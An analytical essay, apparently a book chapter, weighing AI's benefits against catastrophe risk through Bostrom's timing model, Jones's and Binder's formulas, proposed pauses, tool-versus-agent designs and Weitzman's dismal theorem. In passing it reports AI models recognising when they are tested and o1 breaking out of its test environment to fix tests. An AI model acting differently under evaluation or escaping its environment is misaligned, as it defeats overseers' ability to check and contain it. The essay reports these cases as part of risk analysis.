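Bostrom models risk aversion as Jones does, but applies it to years of life instead of consumption. Setting γ to 0.26, a value from studies in health economics, lowers the cutoff from 72% to 61%; Bostrom also tries 0.15 and 0.35. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. Someone with γ = 0.26 would also refuse, but this risk aversion is mild enough that they would accept the same bet at a 40% chance of death, which plenty of people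 would surely refuse. γ can't be raised much further to represent those people, because at 1 or above the formula makes immediate death infinitely bad and rules out every gamble.

The constant death rate is also a weak assumption. It is the simplest way to get a life expectancy of 40 years, but it means that 2.5% of people die in every year of waiting, even the first. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of eight billion people. Most people alive today are young enough to wait a while. With 0.8% in place of 2.5% in the threshold, people whose safety research removes 10% of the risk each year should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. The threshold would be somewhat higher for long waits, since today's population would age in the meantime. The 97% cutoff doesn't change, because it depends only on the average number of years left.

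### Why the pause comes at the end

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Until highly capable AI exists, researchers can study only earlier systems. Once it does, they can examine the system itself, test it under restrictions and use its abilities for safety work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, followed by slower progress as the easier problems run out. In one of his scenarios, the system exists today, and research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years, and 2% from then on. If the starting risk is 5%, the best pause before full deployment is 3.6 months. The best pause is 1.3 years if the starting risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

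Each of those pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed periods of progress ends, so the advice to pause briefly is only as reliable as the guess that the fast progress will be brief. The launch is also still dangerous after the pause. Someone who starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone and waits 1.3 years launches with a 26% chance of doing so.

If people can also choose how soon capable AI arrives, in the model it is often best to speed up. Suppose it would normally arrive in ten years, the starting risk is 20%, and research removes 5% of the risk a year until then. The best plan is to build the system at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come 8.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed.

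Bostrom also lets developers test the system during the pause. At the start, they know only that the risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. With capable AI five years away, the best fixed pause without tests is 1.3 years, and the average risk at launch is 20.2%. With tests, the pause averages 3.2 years and the risk 17.3%. The gain is small partly because he assumes crude tests, which cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Real tests might be worse, since Bengio and colleagues found that AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

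The best length for a pause also depends on how the death rate changes before the launch. If other medical advances cut it to 1 in 1,400, the best pause at a starting risk of 50% grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate is 1.5%. If weapons built with nearly capable AI doubled the death rate instead, the best pause at a starting risk of 80% would shrink from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

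All this assumes that somebody can choose the launch date. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire in practice, such as by driving the work into secret or military programmes, or by becoming a permanent ban. He concludes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

### How certain is the reward?

Bostrom said on the forum LessWrong, where he also published *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". Without discounting, the exact number hardly matters, since a life expectancy of 400 years would still give a cutoff of 90%. A delay between the launch and the treatments doesn't matter much either. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, the cutoff would be 96%.

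The second premise is that any superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone will certainly cure ageing. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who strongly opposes Bostrom's conclusion, agrees in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that the prospects for radical life extension are excellent if people manage to build a superintelligence with the right goals. But neither he nor Bostrom puts a probability on it. Suppose a successful launch has only a 10% chance of leading to a 1,400-year life expectancy, and that otherwise people keep their 40 years. Without discounting, the cutoff is still 77%. A discount rate of 3% alone lowered the cutoff to 44%, but combined with the 10% chance it lowers it to 7%. Someone who both doubts the cure and cares less about distant years would therefore be far more cautious than someone who does only one of these.

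The treatments would also have to reach most people. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that only billionaires might get them. If 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours.

The third premise, that failure means death for everyone, could be wrong in either direction. Bostrom notes that some people might survive an AI with the wrong goals, in which case the tolerable probability of building one would be higher still. Another reader replied that failure could be worse than death, because if a few powerful people controlled the AI, everyone else might live in permanent servitude. The formula can't represent such outcomes, because the worst result it allows is death, which it counts as zero years.

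On his website, Bostrom writes that it is "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum version, he writes "plausible", which is as much as the argument supports.

### Whose years, and what else people want

The fourth premise adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only existing people, and narrows it by counting only the length and quality of their own lives. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to counting only existing people in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. By the same reasoning, he argued, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also thought the conclusion was built into the assumptions, since if only living people count and only AI can save them from death, then of course they should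 bet on AI.

Bostrom replied that his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, states the restriction openly. He added that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care little about people in other countries. He had examined the impersonal view in earlier papers, and thought it useful to work out what follows from any position that philosophers take seriously. He wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or say that he endorses it all things considered. He thought it might be part of a more complicated view, or one of several moral theories that share the decision in a "moral parliament".

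Another reader calculated how much the restriction affects the results. He kept Bostrom's basic model but assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and research reduces it by 10% a year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to 11 years away. People can then expect to live 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the probability of catastrophe at launch is about 6% instead of 19%. Every launch date in Bostrom's basic table became at least four years later, and many became 10 to 20 years later.

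This calculation also weakens the best defence of the restriction. A supporter of Bostrom argued in the same discussion that most people care far more about living relatives than about distant descendants. He cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. But the case for hurrying weakens if people would give up a tenth of a very long life for future generations, even if they care more about their own families.

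Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to the second restriction. He wrote that people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. None of this appears in a count of healthy years. Bostrom answered that caring about one's children is a reason to wait, but caring about one's parents is a reason to hurry. He agreed that a wish for the world to go on belongs in an impersonal analysis, which he had left for later. He added that most people already can't explain the devices they use, and that AI might help them understand the world.

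The answer about the end of the world is the least convincing of these. A person-affecting view that respects people's wishes has to count a living person's wish for humanity to continue, because that person already exists. Häggström similarly argues that if ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they wouldn't answer 95%, or 20%, or even 1%. Overriding them on the ground that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalism. But Häggström cites no survey, so he is guessing, and people might refuse because they don't believe in the 1,000 years.

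Some people may not want to live for centuries. Bostrom considers the idea that a life is like a cup, full at about 70 years, after which more years add little. If that is right, people should wait much longer before launching. Bostrom suspects that the idea reflects the pain, illness and loneliness of old age, which his imagined medicine would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that old people value the time they have left, but not how much anyone would value more years after living for centuries.

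Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's caveats excuse him. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom say that he merely calculated what one view implies. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and forget the conditions, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Bostrom does state the conditions, but he leaves them out at the points readers are most likely to remember. He calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on the person-affecting view. In the forum discussion he warned that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", but he had titled his own table of cutoffs "Acceptable AI-risk".

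### Which features carry over

Bostrom prefers the comparison with surgery mainly because of baseline risk, but baseline risk counts in favour of a gamble only when the gamble might reduce it. A roulette player will also die one day, but winning the game doesn't postpone that death.

The baseline also differs between the heart patient and humanity. The patient has months to live, while the average person has 40 years. A closer case would be a healthy 33-year-old who hears of an untried operation against ageing. Humanity as a whole has no comparable illness, because new people replace those who die. Bostrom expects other threats to humanity's survival to grow, but his 97% comes entirely from the deaths of individuals.

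Surgery is the better comparison for the size of the gain. A player who survives Russian roulette is no healthier than before, whereas a superintelligence that went well might save many of the people it had put in danger.

Surgery also gets safer with time, while the odds of dying in Russian roulette stay at one in six. Hunt and Yampolskiy think no amount of research can make superintelligence controllable, which would make AI more like roulette. Bostrom assumes that waiting makes AI safer, and most of his results depend on how much safer. But surgeons improve by operating on many patients, and a failure with the first superintelligence could kill everyone. Developers can practise only on weaker systems, or on the superintelligence itself under restrictions.

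Finally, a heart patient decides whether to have the operation. Kulveit pointed out that in Bostrom's analysis a planner seems to decide for the patient. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that his calculations could inform whoever makes the choice about AI. At present the companies are making that choice, and Russell's comparison to Russian roulette is accurate on this point, though it is flawed as an account of the benefits. Häggström would require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

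## Whether the benefits require the risk

Bostrom's heart patient chooses between a dangerous operation and no treatment. If there were also a drug that did half as much good and almost never killed anyone, the operation would be worth choosing only if it were better than the drug. People who ask whether AI is worth the risk often don't consider safer ways to get some of the same benefits.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the probability depends on how people build AI, so they have to ask how to build it as well as whether to. They have at least four options:

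- Full speed: companies build more and more capable general systems as fast as they can.
- Delay: companies build the same systems later, or more slowly, and use the time to make them safer.
- Narrower systems: companies build AI that is powerful in a limited field, or that only gives advice, and leave out general systems that act on their own.
- Never: everyone gives up superintelligence permanently.

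Hardly anyone argues that superintelligence should never be built. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban with no end date, but according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* even they seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. Comparing "AI" with "no AI" therefore leaves out the options that most critics of full-speed development want.

Jones's formula can show how much a safer alternative matters. With γ = 2, AI that brings 10% growth and halves the death rate has a cutoff probability of 29% if the alternative is no AI. Suppose narrower systems could bring 4% growth and cut the death rate by a quarter, with no danger of extinction. Welfare would then be 7/0.0175 − 1/0.0575, or 383, compared with 325 for no AI and 458 for the powerful AI. The cutoff for the powerful AI falls to 1 − 383/458, about 16%. The figures for the narrower systems' benefits are invented, but any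 safe alternative that does some good lowers the cutoff, and one that did as much good as the powerful AI would lower it to zero.

### Do the benefits and the danger come together?

Jones thinks the benefits and danger of AI are correlated, because AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also more likely to be powerful enough to threaten humanity. So nobody can count on 10% growth and also dismiss the danger on the ground that AI will never be very powerful. But Jones is comparing futures in which AI turns out weak or strong, not designs that engineers could choose between. The correlation could hold even if some powerful designs had most of the benefits and little of the danger.

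In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argues that the danger lies in one narrow kind of system. He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that sends a language model its goal and situation, carries out the next step the model suggests, and repeats. Millions of software developers use agents like this without anyone fearing that they will go rogue. Newport worries about agents that have hacking tools, a model stripped of its safeguards, few checks on what they do, and days to run without supervision. He thinks AI companies could stop working on these with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue", because most of what people like doing with language models, or hope to do soon, doesn't need them.

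Newport is probably right that few customers need hacking tools or AI without safeguards. AI that works unsupervised for long periods is harder to give up. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that companies are making AI act more independently because their users want it. Newport's argument also covers only present and near-future uses. He doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, so he doesn't need to ask whether narrower systems could halve the death rate or cure ageing.

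### Tools instead of agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI should be a tool, like Google Maps. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve a goal. The tool shows the result to a person, who can ignore it, while the agent carries out the action.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, makes perhaps the strongest case for stopping at AI tools. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high ability, generality and autonomy in one system. AlphaGo plays the board game Go at a superhuman level but can do nothing else. A small language model can discuss almost anything but isn't very capable. Aguirre would allow systems like these, take great care with those that combine two of the properties, and ban those that fully combine all three.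 Medicine would still advance, because biologists and chemists would have much better tools, and he concludes that "we may lose surprisingly little".

He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that if people wait until they know how to make more powerful AI safe, they can still build it and almost everyone will still benefit, whereas rushing could kill everyone. The claim about "almost everyone" holds only if the wait is short, because at today's death rate more than 600 million people would die during a ten-year wait.

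*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI tool called Scientist AI. One part would come up with theories that could explain the data, and another would use them to calculate how likely an answer is to be true. Engineers would train it to explain what people do instead of imitating them, and its training would not depend on the effects of its answers in the world. Scientists could use it to choose experiments, and companies could use it to check an agent's next action and block it if it was too likely to do harm. The paper sets out a research plan, and no working system existed when it was published.

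In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI and statistics, doubts that AI tools would stay tools, because agents are faster and learn better. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, improving the program can at most double its speed. A rival firm that removes the supervisor will win. An AI that chooses which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think should also learn more than one that can't. And because an agent can choose only to answer questions, it should never do worse than a tool, given enough data to learn when to do that.

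The argument about speed is much weaker in medicine than in trading. If a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, mostly because of clinical trials, and scientists spend one month of that time checking the AI's proposals, skipping their check would save less than 1% of the time. The argument about learning does apply to medicine. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can use its own probabilities to work out which experiment would be most informative, without pursuing any goal in the world, and people can then run the experiment. It is an open question whether that would work as well as an agent.

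Engineers also may not be able to make a tool when they try. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AI systems become more driven as companies train them to be more effective, and gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That is a good reason not to expect today's training methods to produce tools, but a weaker objection to Scientist AI, which would need different methods.

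If Branwen is right that firms and armies will prefer agents, then limiting AI to tools would require enforcement, but it doesn't follow that finding cures requires agents. Aguirre accepts the need for enforcement and wants governments to limit the computing power that companies can use. Tools would also be dangerous, since they could help someone design chemical weapons. Aguirre answers "a clear...maybe" when asked whether people could manage such dangers.

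Narrower systems would also make it less harmful to wait for superintelligence. In Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the optimal pause gets longer when medicine developed without superintelligence lowers the death rate. If people became confident that such medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could postpone superintelligence for 50 years with less risk of dying first than in a ten-year wait today, according to the paper. Bostrom doesn't expect such treatments soon, because trials are slow and distributing a new treatment worldwide takes time.

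### What 90 days would cost

Amodei thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. But he wants to slow down what he calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. As Amodei words it, the rule would still let the company sell the new model in the meantime, so it would mainly delay the benefits of later models.

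Some simple arithmetic gives the price of such a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, 15.3 million people die in 90 days, or 0.19% of humanity. Suppose that AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, and that only lives count. The delay is then worth it if it lowers the catastrophe probability by more than 0.19 percentage points, because each percentage point is worth 80 million lives on average. For a delay of t days, when AI would have prevented a share s of the deaths, the rule is

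reduction needed = s × 170,000 × t / 8,000,000,000

A waiting period could delay superintelligence by more or less than its own length. The waits would add up because the rule would apply to each new model, but researchers would lose less than the full wait each time because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put both effects into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

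| Assumption | Deaths during the delay that AI would have prevented | Reduction in catastrophe probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 37-day delay | 6.3 million | 0.08 points |
| 90-day delay | 15.3 million | 0.19 points |
| 126-day delay | 21.4 million | 0.27 points |
| One-year delay | 62 million | 0.78 points |
| 90 days, but AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths | 1.5 million | 0.02 points |
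| 90 days, counting future people a hundred times as numerous as those alive | 15.3 million | 0.002 points |

Most of the assumptions behind the 0.19-point requirement favour a faster launch. One is that AI would prevent every death from its first day, which no technology would do. Another is that a faster launch saves lives even if it ends in catastrophe. If the catastrophe probability is 20%, correcting the second assumption alone lowers the requirement from 0.19 to 0.15 points. Counting years of life can lower it further, because most people who die in a given week are old. If saving them would give them ten more years, and a catastrophe takes 40 years from the average person, the requirement falls to about 0.05 points. That reduction disappears if AI cures ageing, because the old would then have as many years to lose as the young.

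How hard it is to remove 0.19 percentage points of risk in 90 days depends on how large the risk is. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, safety researchers have to remove about a fiftieth of it. If it is 1%, they have to remove about a fifth. If it is 0.1%, no 90-day delay can be worth it on these assumptions, because the total risk is less than 0.19 points. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk every year, one of the rates in Bostrom's model, then 90 days removes about 2.6% of it, and the delay is worth it if the probability of catastrophe is above roughly 7%.

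A delay looks worse if the only benefit of AI is wealth. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends Jones's simple model by letting the economy grow at 2% a year even when the AI is off. In one case, this shortens the best period for running the AI from 37 years to 15. Houlden also considers a six-month pause before AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. The pause lowers that chance to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases, the lost growth outweighs the added safety. The pause is worthwhile only when risk aversion is low and either the future is given a lot of weight or the risk falls to 0.9%. Low risk aversion favors the pause because, in Jones's model, people with low risk aversion run the AI for decades, so they benefit from a lower yearly risk for much longer.

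### When a delay buys nothing

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Postponing AI's benefits by two to three days would lose at most about half a million lives, which a 0.006 percentage point reduction in risk would justify. But so short a postponement also adds very little time for safety research.

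Amodei's waiting period would do more. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges and, as Gould and Bostock point out, they fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. Anthropic has so far promised only a 14-day wait, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

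Extra time helps only if people use it for safety. Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that "we must make wise use of the time we gain", but banning one use of a model doesn't make anyone use it for safety work. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a stricter rule. A company would register each new version of a model with an auditor, and for a fixed number of days its staff could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The company could keep training the model during that period, partly because a ban on training would let improved methods pile up and then take effect all at once.

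Delaying a launch can increase the risk of catastrophe if a rival might launch first. Suppose a company's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if launched today, and waiting would lower this to 9%. If there is a 20% chance that a careless rival launches first, and the rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall probability after the delay is 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 20% = 11.2%. The delay reduces the risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 9%.

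In *The Suicide Region*, Tan uses this kind of pressure to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI development when standard investment theory favors waiting. In that theory, a firm facing great uncertainty should delay a decision it can't reverse, because it may learn something in the meantime. Both countries acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe, but Tan models them as players who each fear that the other will move first.

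Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much room this leaves. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research now and negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as it could without losing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. Both could be right, since a lead might be long enough to allow a delay of four months but not one of ten years. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's race to the front encourages others to race. If so, a leader who slows down may slow the others too, so the chance of being overtaken is not fixed.

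### When to stop waiting

The arithmetic of 170,000 deaths a day counts people who die while humanity goes on. A model that Binder published in 2021, and that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises in a sentence, ignores those deaths and asks only how to give humanity the best chance of surviving. Let h be the yearly chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, wipes out humanity. Let P(t) be the chance that a superintelligence launched after t years is safe. Binder assumes that a safe one ends all later danger and an unsafe one kills everyone. The chance that humanity survives is then

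e^(−ht) × P(t)

This is largest when P′(t)/P(t) = h. People should wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch is greater than h, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If another year of research raises the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 91%, that is growth of 1.1%, so waiting is right if h is 0.1% and wrong if h is 2%.

If research reduces the danger of a launch at a rate r, people should launch once that danger has fallen to h/(h + r). With r at 10% a year and h at 0.1%, that threshold is a 1% probability of catastrophe. A government that sees a 1% chance each year of losing a nuclear war might use that number for h, and would then launch at 9%. Binder concludes that sharing a safety technique can backfire, because it may reduce the danger enough to tempt such a government to launch, but not enough to justify the launch for humanity as a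 whole. That is true only if the government would otherwise have waited until the danger was lower still. If it was going to launch at 9% anyway, a technique that reduces the danger to 5% is an improvement.

If h stays above some minimum, Binder's rule never recommends waiting forever, because humanity would be certain to die out eventually while it waited, and even a very dangerous launch offers a better chance of survival. Someone who accepts the rule but wants to give up superintelligence permanently has to believe that people can bring the other dangers close to zero without it.

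## Reasons to think that extinction cannot simply be weighed

Jones, Bostrom and Binder disagree about how much danger is worth accepting, but they all weigh extinction like any other bad outcome, by its size and probability. Some critics think extinction is a kind of loss that cannot be weighed this way. Others think that nobody knows the probabilities well enough, or that calculations combining tiny probabilities with vast losses give absurd answers.

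### The death of some and the death of everyone

Jones admits that his model treats a disaster certain to kill 10% of humanity as equivalent to one with a 10% chance of killing everyone, because each gives any particular person a 10% chance of dying. He adds that many people feel the two should not count equally, and that accounting for this feeling could lower his cutoffs.

A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* used the same point against Bostrom on LessWrong. Bostrom wrote in a footnote that the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected share of people who die at the launch. His simplest rule favours launching at any probability up to 97%. The reader argued that this rule would also make it right to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The arithmetic is correct, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years per person, slightly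 more than the 40 years people now have left.

Almost everyone would call that plan an atrocity. Yet 240 million people would survive it, roughly as many as were alive two thousand years ago, and their descendants could rebuild. The gamble has a 97% chance of killing everyone, so there would probably be no descendants. The reader concluded that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the gamble is worse than the massacre.

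Bostrom replied that his rule is only a test of when a launch raises life expectancy, and that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance. Murder is worse than an accident with the same death toll, but few people would call it an accident if a company launched a system that it expected to kill everyone. Bostrom's better reply is that the massacre leaves a few people with very long lives and everyone else dead, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate. Someone who minds unequal outcomes for their own sake could prefer the gamble.

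The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that extinction is different in kind from other catastrophes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends a human history that may have barely begun. He expected most people to disagree. Leigh makes a similar point in the lecture that the Australian Treasury published. Economists mostly study mistakes that people can recover from. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans, and the population eventually recovered, but after extinction there would be no later generation to repair the damage.

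Extinction would also deprive people alive today of more than their remaining years. Leigh notes that artists imagine others building on their ideas, and parents dream about the lives of their great-great-grandchildren. If people learned that humanity would end painlessly in 2150, many would lose the point of what they are doing, even though nobody now alive would lose much time.

These are good reasons to think extinction is a greater loss than the deaths alone, but a greater loss can still be weighed against AI's benefits. Jones's model gives a cutoff of 29% for AI that brings both fast growth and longer lives. If the end of humanity is a further loss that Jones doesn't count, and is as large as all the welfare people would have without AI, the cutoff falls to 17%. If the further loss is ten times as large, the cutoff falls to 3.6%. It reaches zero only if the loss is infinite, and neither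 Parfit nor Leigh argues that it is.

Matthew Barnett, who argues against pausing AI, thinks the further loss is much smaller than most people in this debate assume. He says extinction would be a devastating tragedy because it would kill eight billion people, but the AI systems that killed them could go on to build a valuable civilisation of their own. On this view, faster medical progress could save enough lives to justify a slightly higher chance of extinction. Barnett adds that people who would let billions die early for the sake of the distant future are the ones who appear to undervalue human lives.

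Barnett's argument depends on AI systems having lives that are good for them, and nobody knows whether they can have wellbeing at all. These successors would also have just killed everyone, which is a reason to doubt that they would go on to create a good future. If there is a 1 in 4 chance that they would create as much value as humans would have, three quarters of the expected loss remains. And even if Barnett is completely right, his argument removes only the loss of the distant future. A 2% probability of catastrophe would still mean an expected 160 million deaths among people alive today.

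### Probabilities that nobody knows

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they don't. Economists now call the second kind Knightian uncertainty, and an AI catastrophe belongs to it because nobody can work out its probability from past cases, as an insurer would. Critics conclude that multiplying a loss by such a probability only makes a guess look rigorous.

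People still have to decide when they don't know the probability, and a company that launches an AI acts as if the probability were below its cutoff. Leigh accepts that Knightian uncertainty makes expected value harder to use, but argues that giving up cost-benefit analysis would leave people with no disciplined way to account for the size of the loss. A rough range is also sometimes enough. Someone who accepts Jones's 29% cutoff and is sure that the probability of catastrophe lies between 1% and 20% can conclude that the risk is worth taking. If AI brings only growth, the cutoff in Jones's model is 4.9%, which falls inside that range, so the range doesn't settle the decision.

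The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that unknown probabilities cause much worse trouble than this, and he proved a result he named the "dismal theorem". He was writing about the climate, but his short list of other dangers that might be comparable includes "runaway computer systems".

The theorem combines two facts. The first is that people who don't know how widely outcomes vary have to allow for more extreme ones. If a quantity follows a bell curve and people know its average and standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), the chance of a result six standard deviations below the average is about 1 in a billion. If they know the average but have to estimate the standard deviation from five measurements, the chance is about 1 in 1,100. More measurements help, but the record contains few disasters,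 so the extremes stay uncertain. Economists call a distribution fat-tailed when the chance of an outcome shrinks only slowly as the outcome gets worse.

The other fact is that, with the usual utility functions, the harm grows very quickly as people approach destitution. With γ = 2, each tenfold fall in consumption makes the loss of utility about ten times as large. The table uses invented probabilities to show the combined effect of the two facts.

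| Consumption falls to | Loss of utility | Chance with a thin tail | Expected loss | Chance with a fat tail | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 100 million | 0.000001 | 1 in 800 | 0.12 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in a billion billion | almost none | 1 in 2,700 | 0.37 |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | smaller still | almost none | 1 in 6,400 | 1.6 |
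| 1/100,000 | 99,999 | smaller still | almost none | 1 in 12,500 | 8.0 |

The first row makes up almost all of the total when the tail is thin, so an economist can ignore the rest. With the fat tail, every row adds more than the one before, so the total has no limit. Weitzman's proof concerns the value of moving a little consumption into the future, which becomes infinite in the same way.

He avoids the conclusion that people should spend everything they have on prevention by giving civilisation a finite value, measured in units of present consumption. Suppose the value is 1,000. With γ = 2, utility is then 1,001 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, so utility today is 1,000. A 0.5% chance of losing everything lowers expected utility to 995. To remove the danger, people should be willing to cut their consumption until 1,001 − 1/c is also 995. This happens when c is 1/6, which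 means giving up as much as 83% of what they consume.

The same sum gives very different answers for other values of civilisation:

| Value of what the catastrophe destroys | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|
| 6 | 3% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Jones uses 6 for a year of life. Weitzman puts a single statistical life at roughly 100 and thinks civilisation is worth much more than that per person, but he can't say how much more. Even with the floor in place, the answer depends mainly on that value, which nobody can measure.

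### What is left of the dismal theorem

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, applies the theorem to a building code. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in 100 years might forbid building within 100 metres of a fault. If they then consider rarer and stronger earthquakes, the safe distance usually changes little. If the theorem applied, the distance would keep growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, so no distance would be right.

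Nordhaus thinks real problems of this kind are hard to find. The theorem requires both a fat enough tail and a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and he considers the second requirement unrealistic. With such a function, if $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, people should pay it even if the chance of a collision were one in a number written as 10 followed by a million zeros. Real societies accept a tiny chance of ruin when removing it would be extremely expensive.

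Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, examines the main criticisms and finds that only one holds up. Several economists argued that an infinite value for the first dollar of prevention means only that people should spend something, since later dollars are worth less. Millner answers that this assumes the money guarantees protection, and that the problem can return if the worst could happen however much people spend. Other critics argued that physics limits how far the planet can warm within any given time. Millner replies that any chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite when γ is 1 or more.

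The criticism he accepts is about the utility function. A function with a floor gives finite answers, but someone must choose the floor, which means deciding how bad the end of civilisation would be. Millner treats that as partly an ethical question and doubts that surveys could settle it. Even if every individual puts a limit on how bad a catastrophe could be, society's total may have no limit, because a handful of extremely risk-averse people can dominate it. Weitzman (2011) answered his critics by saying he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the technicalities.

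The theorem is less of a problem for Jones's model than for climate models. Jones's model assigns death a utility of zero and life today a utility of 6, so the expected loss from extinction can't be more than 6, however uncertain its probability is. Only an outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude, could make the loss larger.

Weitzman's way of comparing dangers is more useful for AI than his proof. He worried less about asteroids, because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and past collisions, and less about genetically modified crops, because natural selection has already tested countless mutations, which makes it unlikely that an artificial gene would spread through wild plants. He worried about the climate because neither past experience nor any general principle put a reassuring limit on the damage. AI resembles the climate in this respect, since we have no past experience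 of superintelligence and no principle that assures us it would be harmless.

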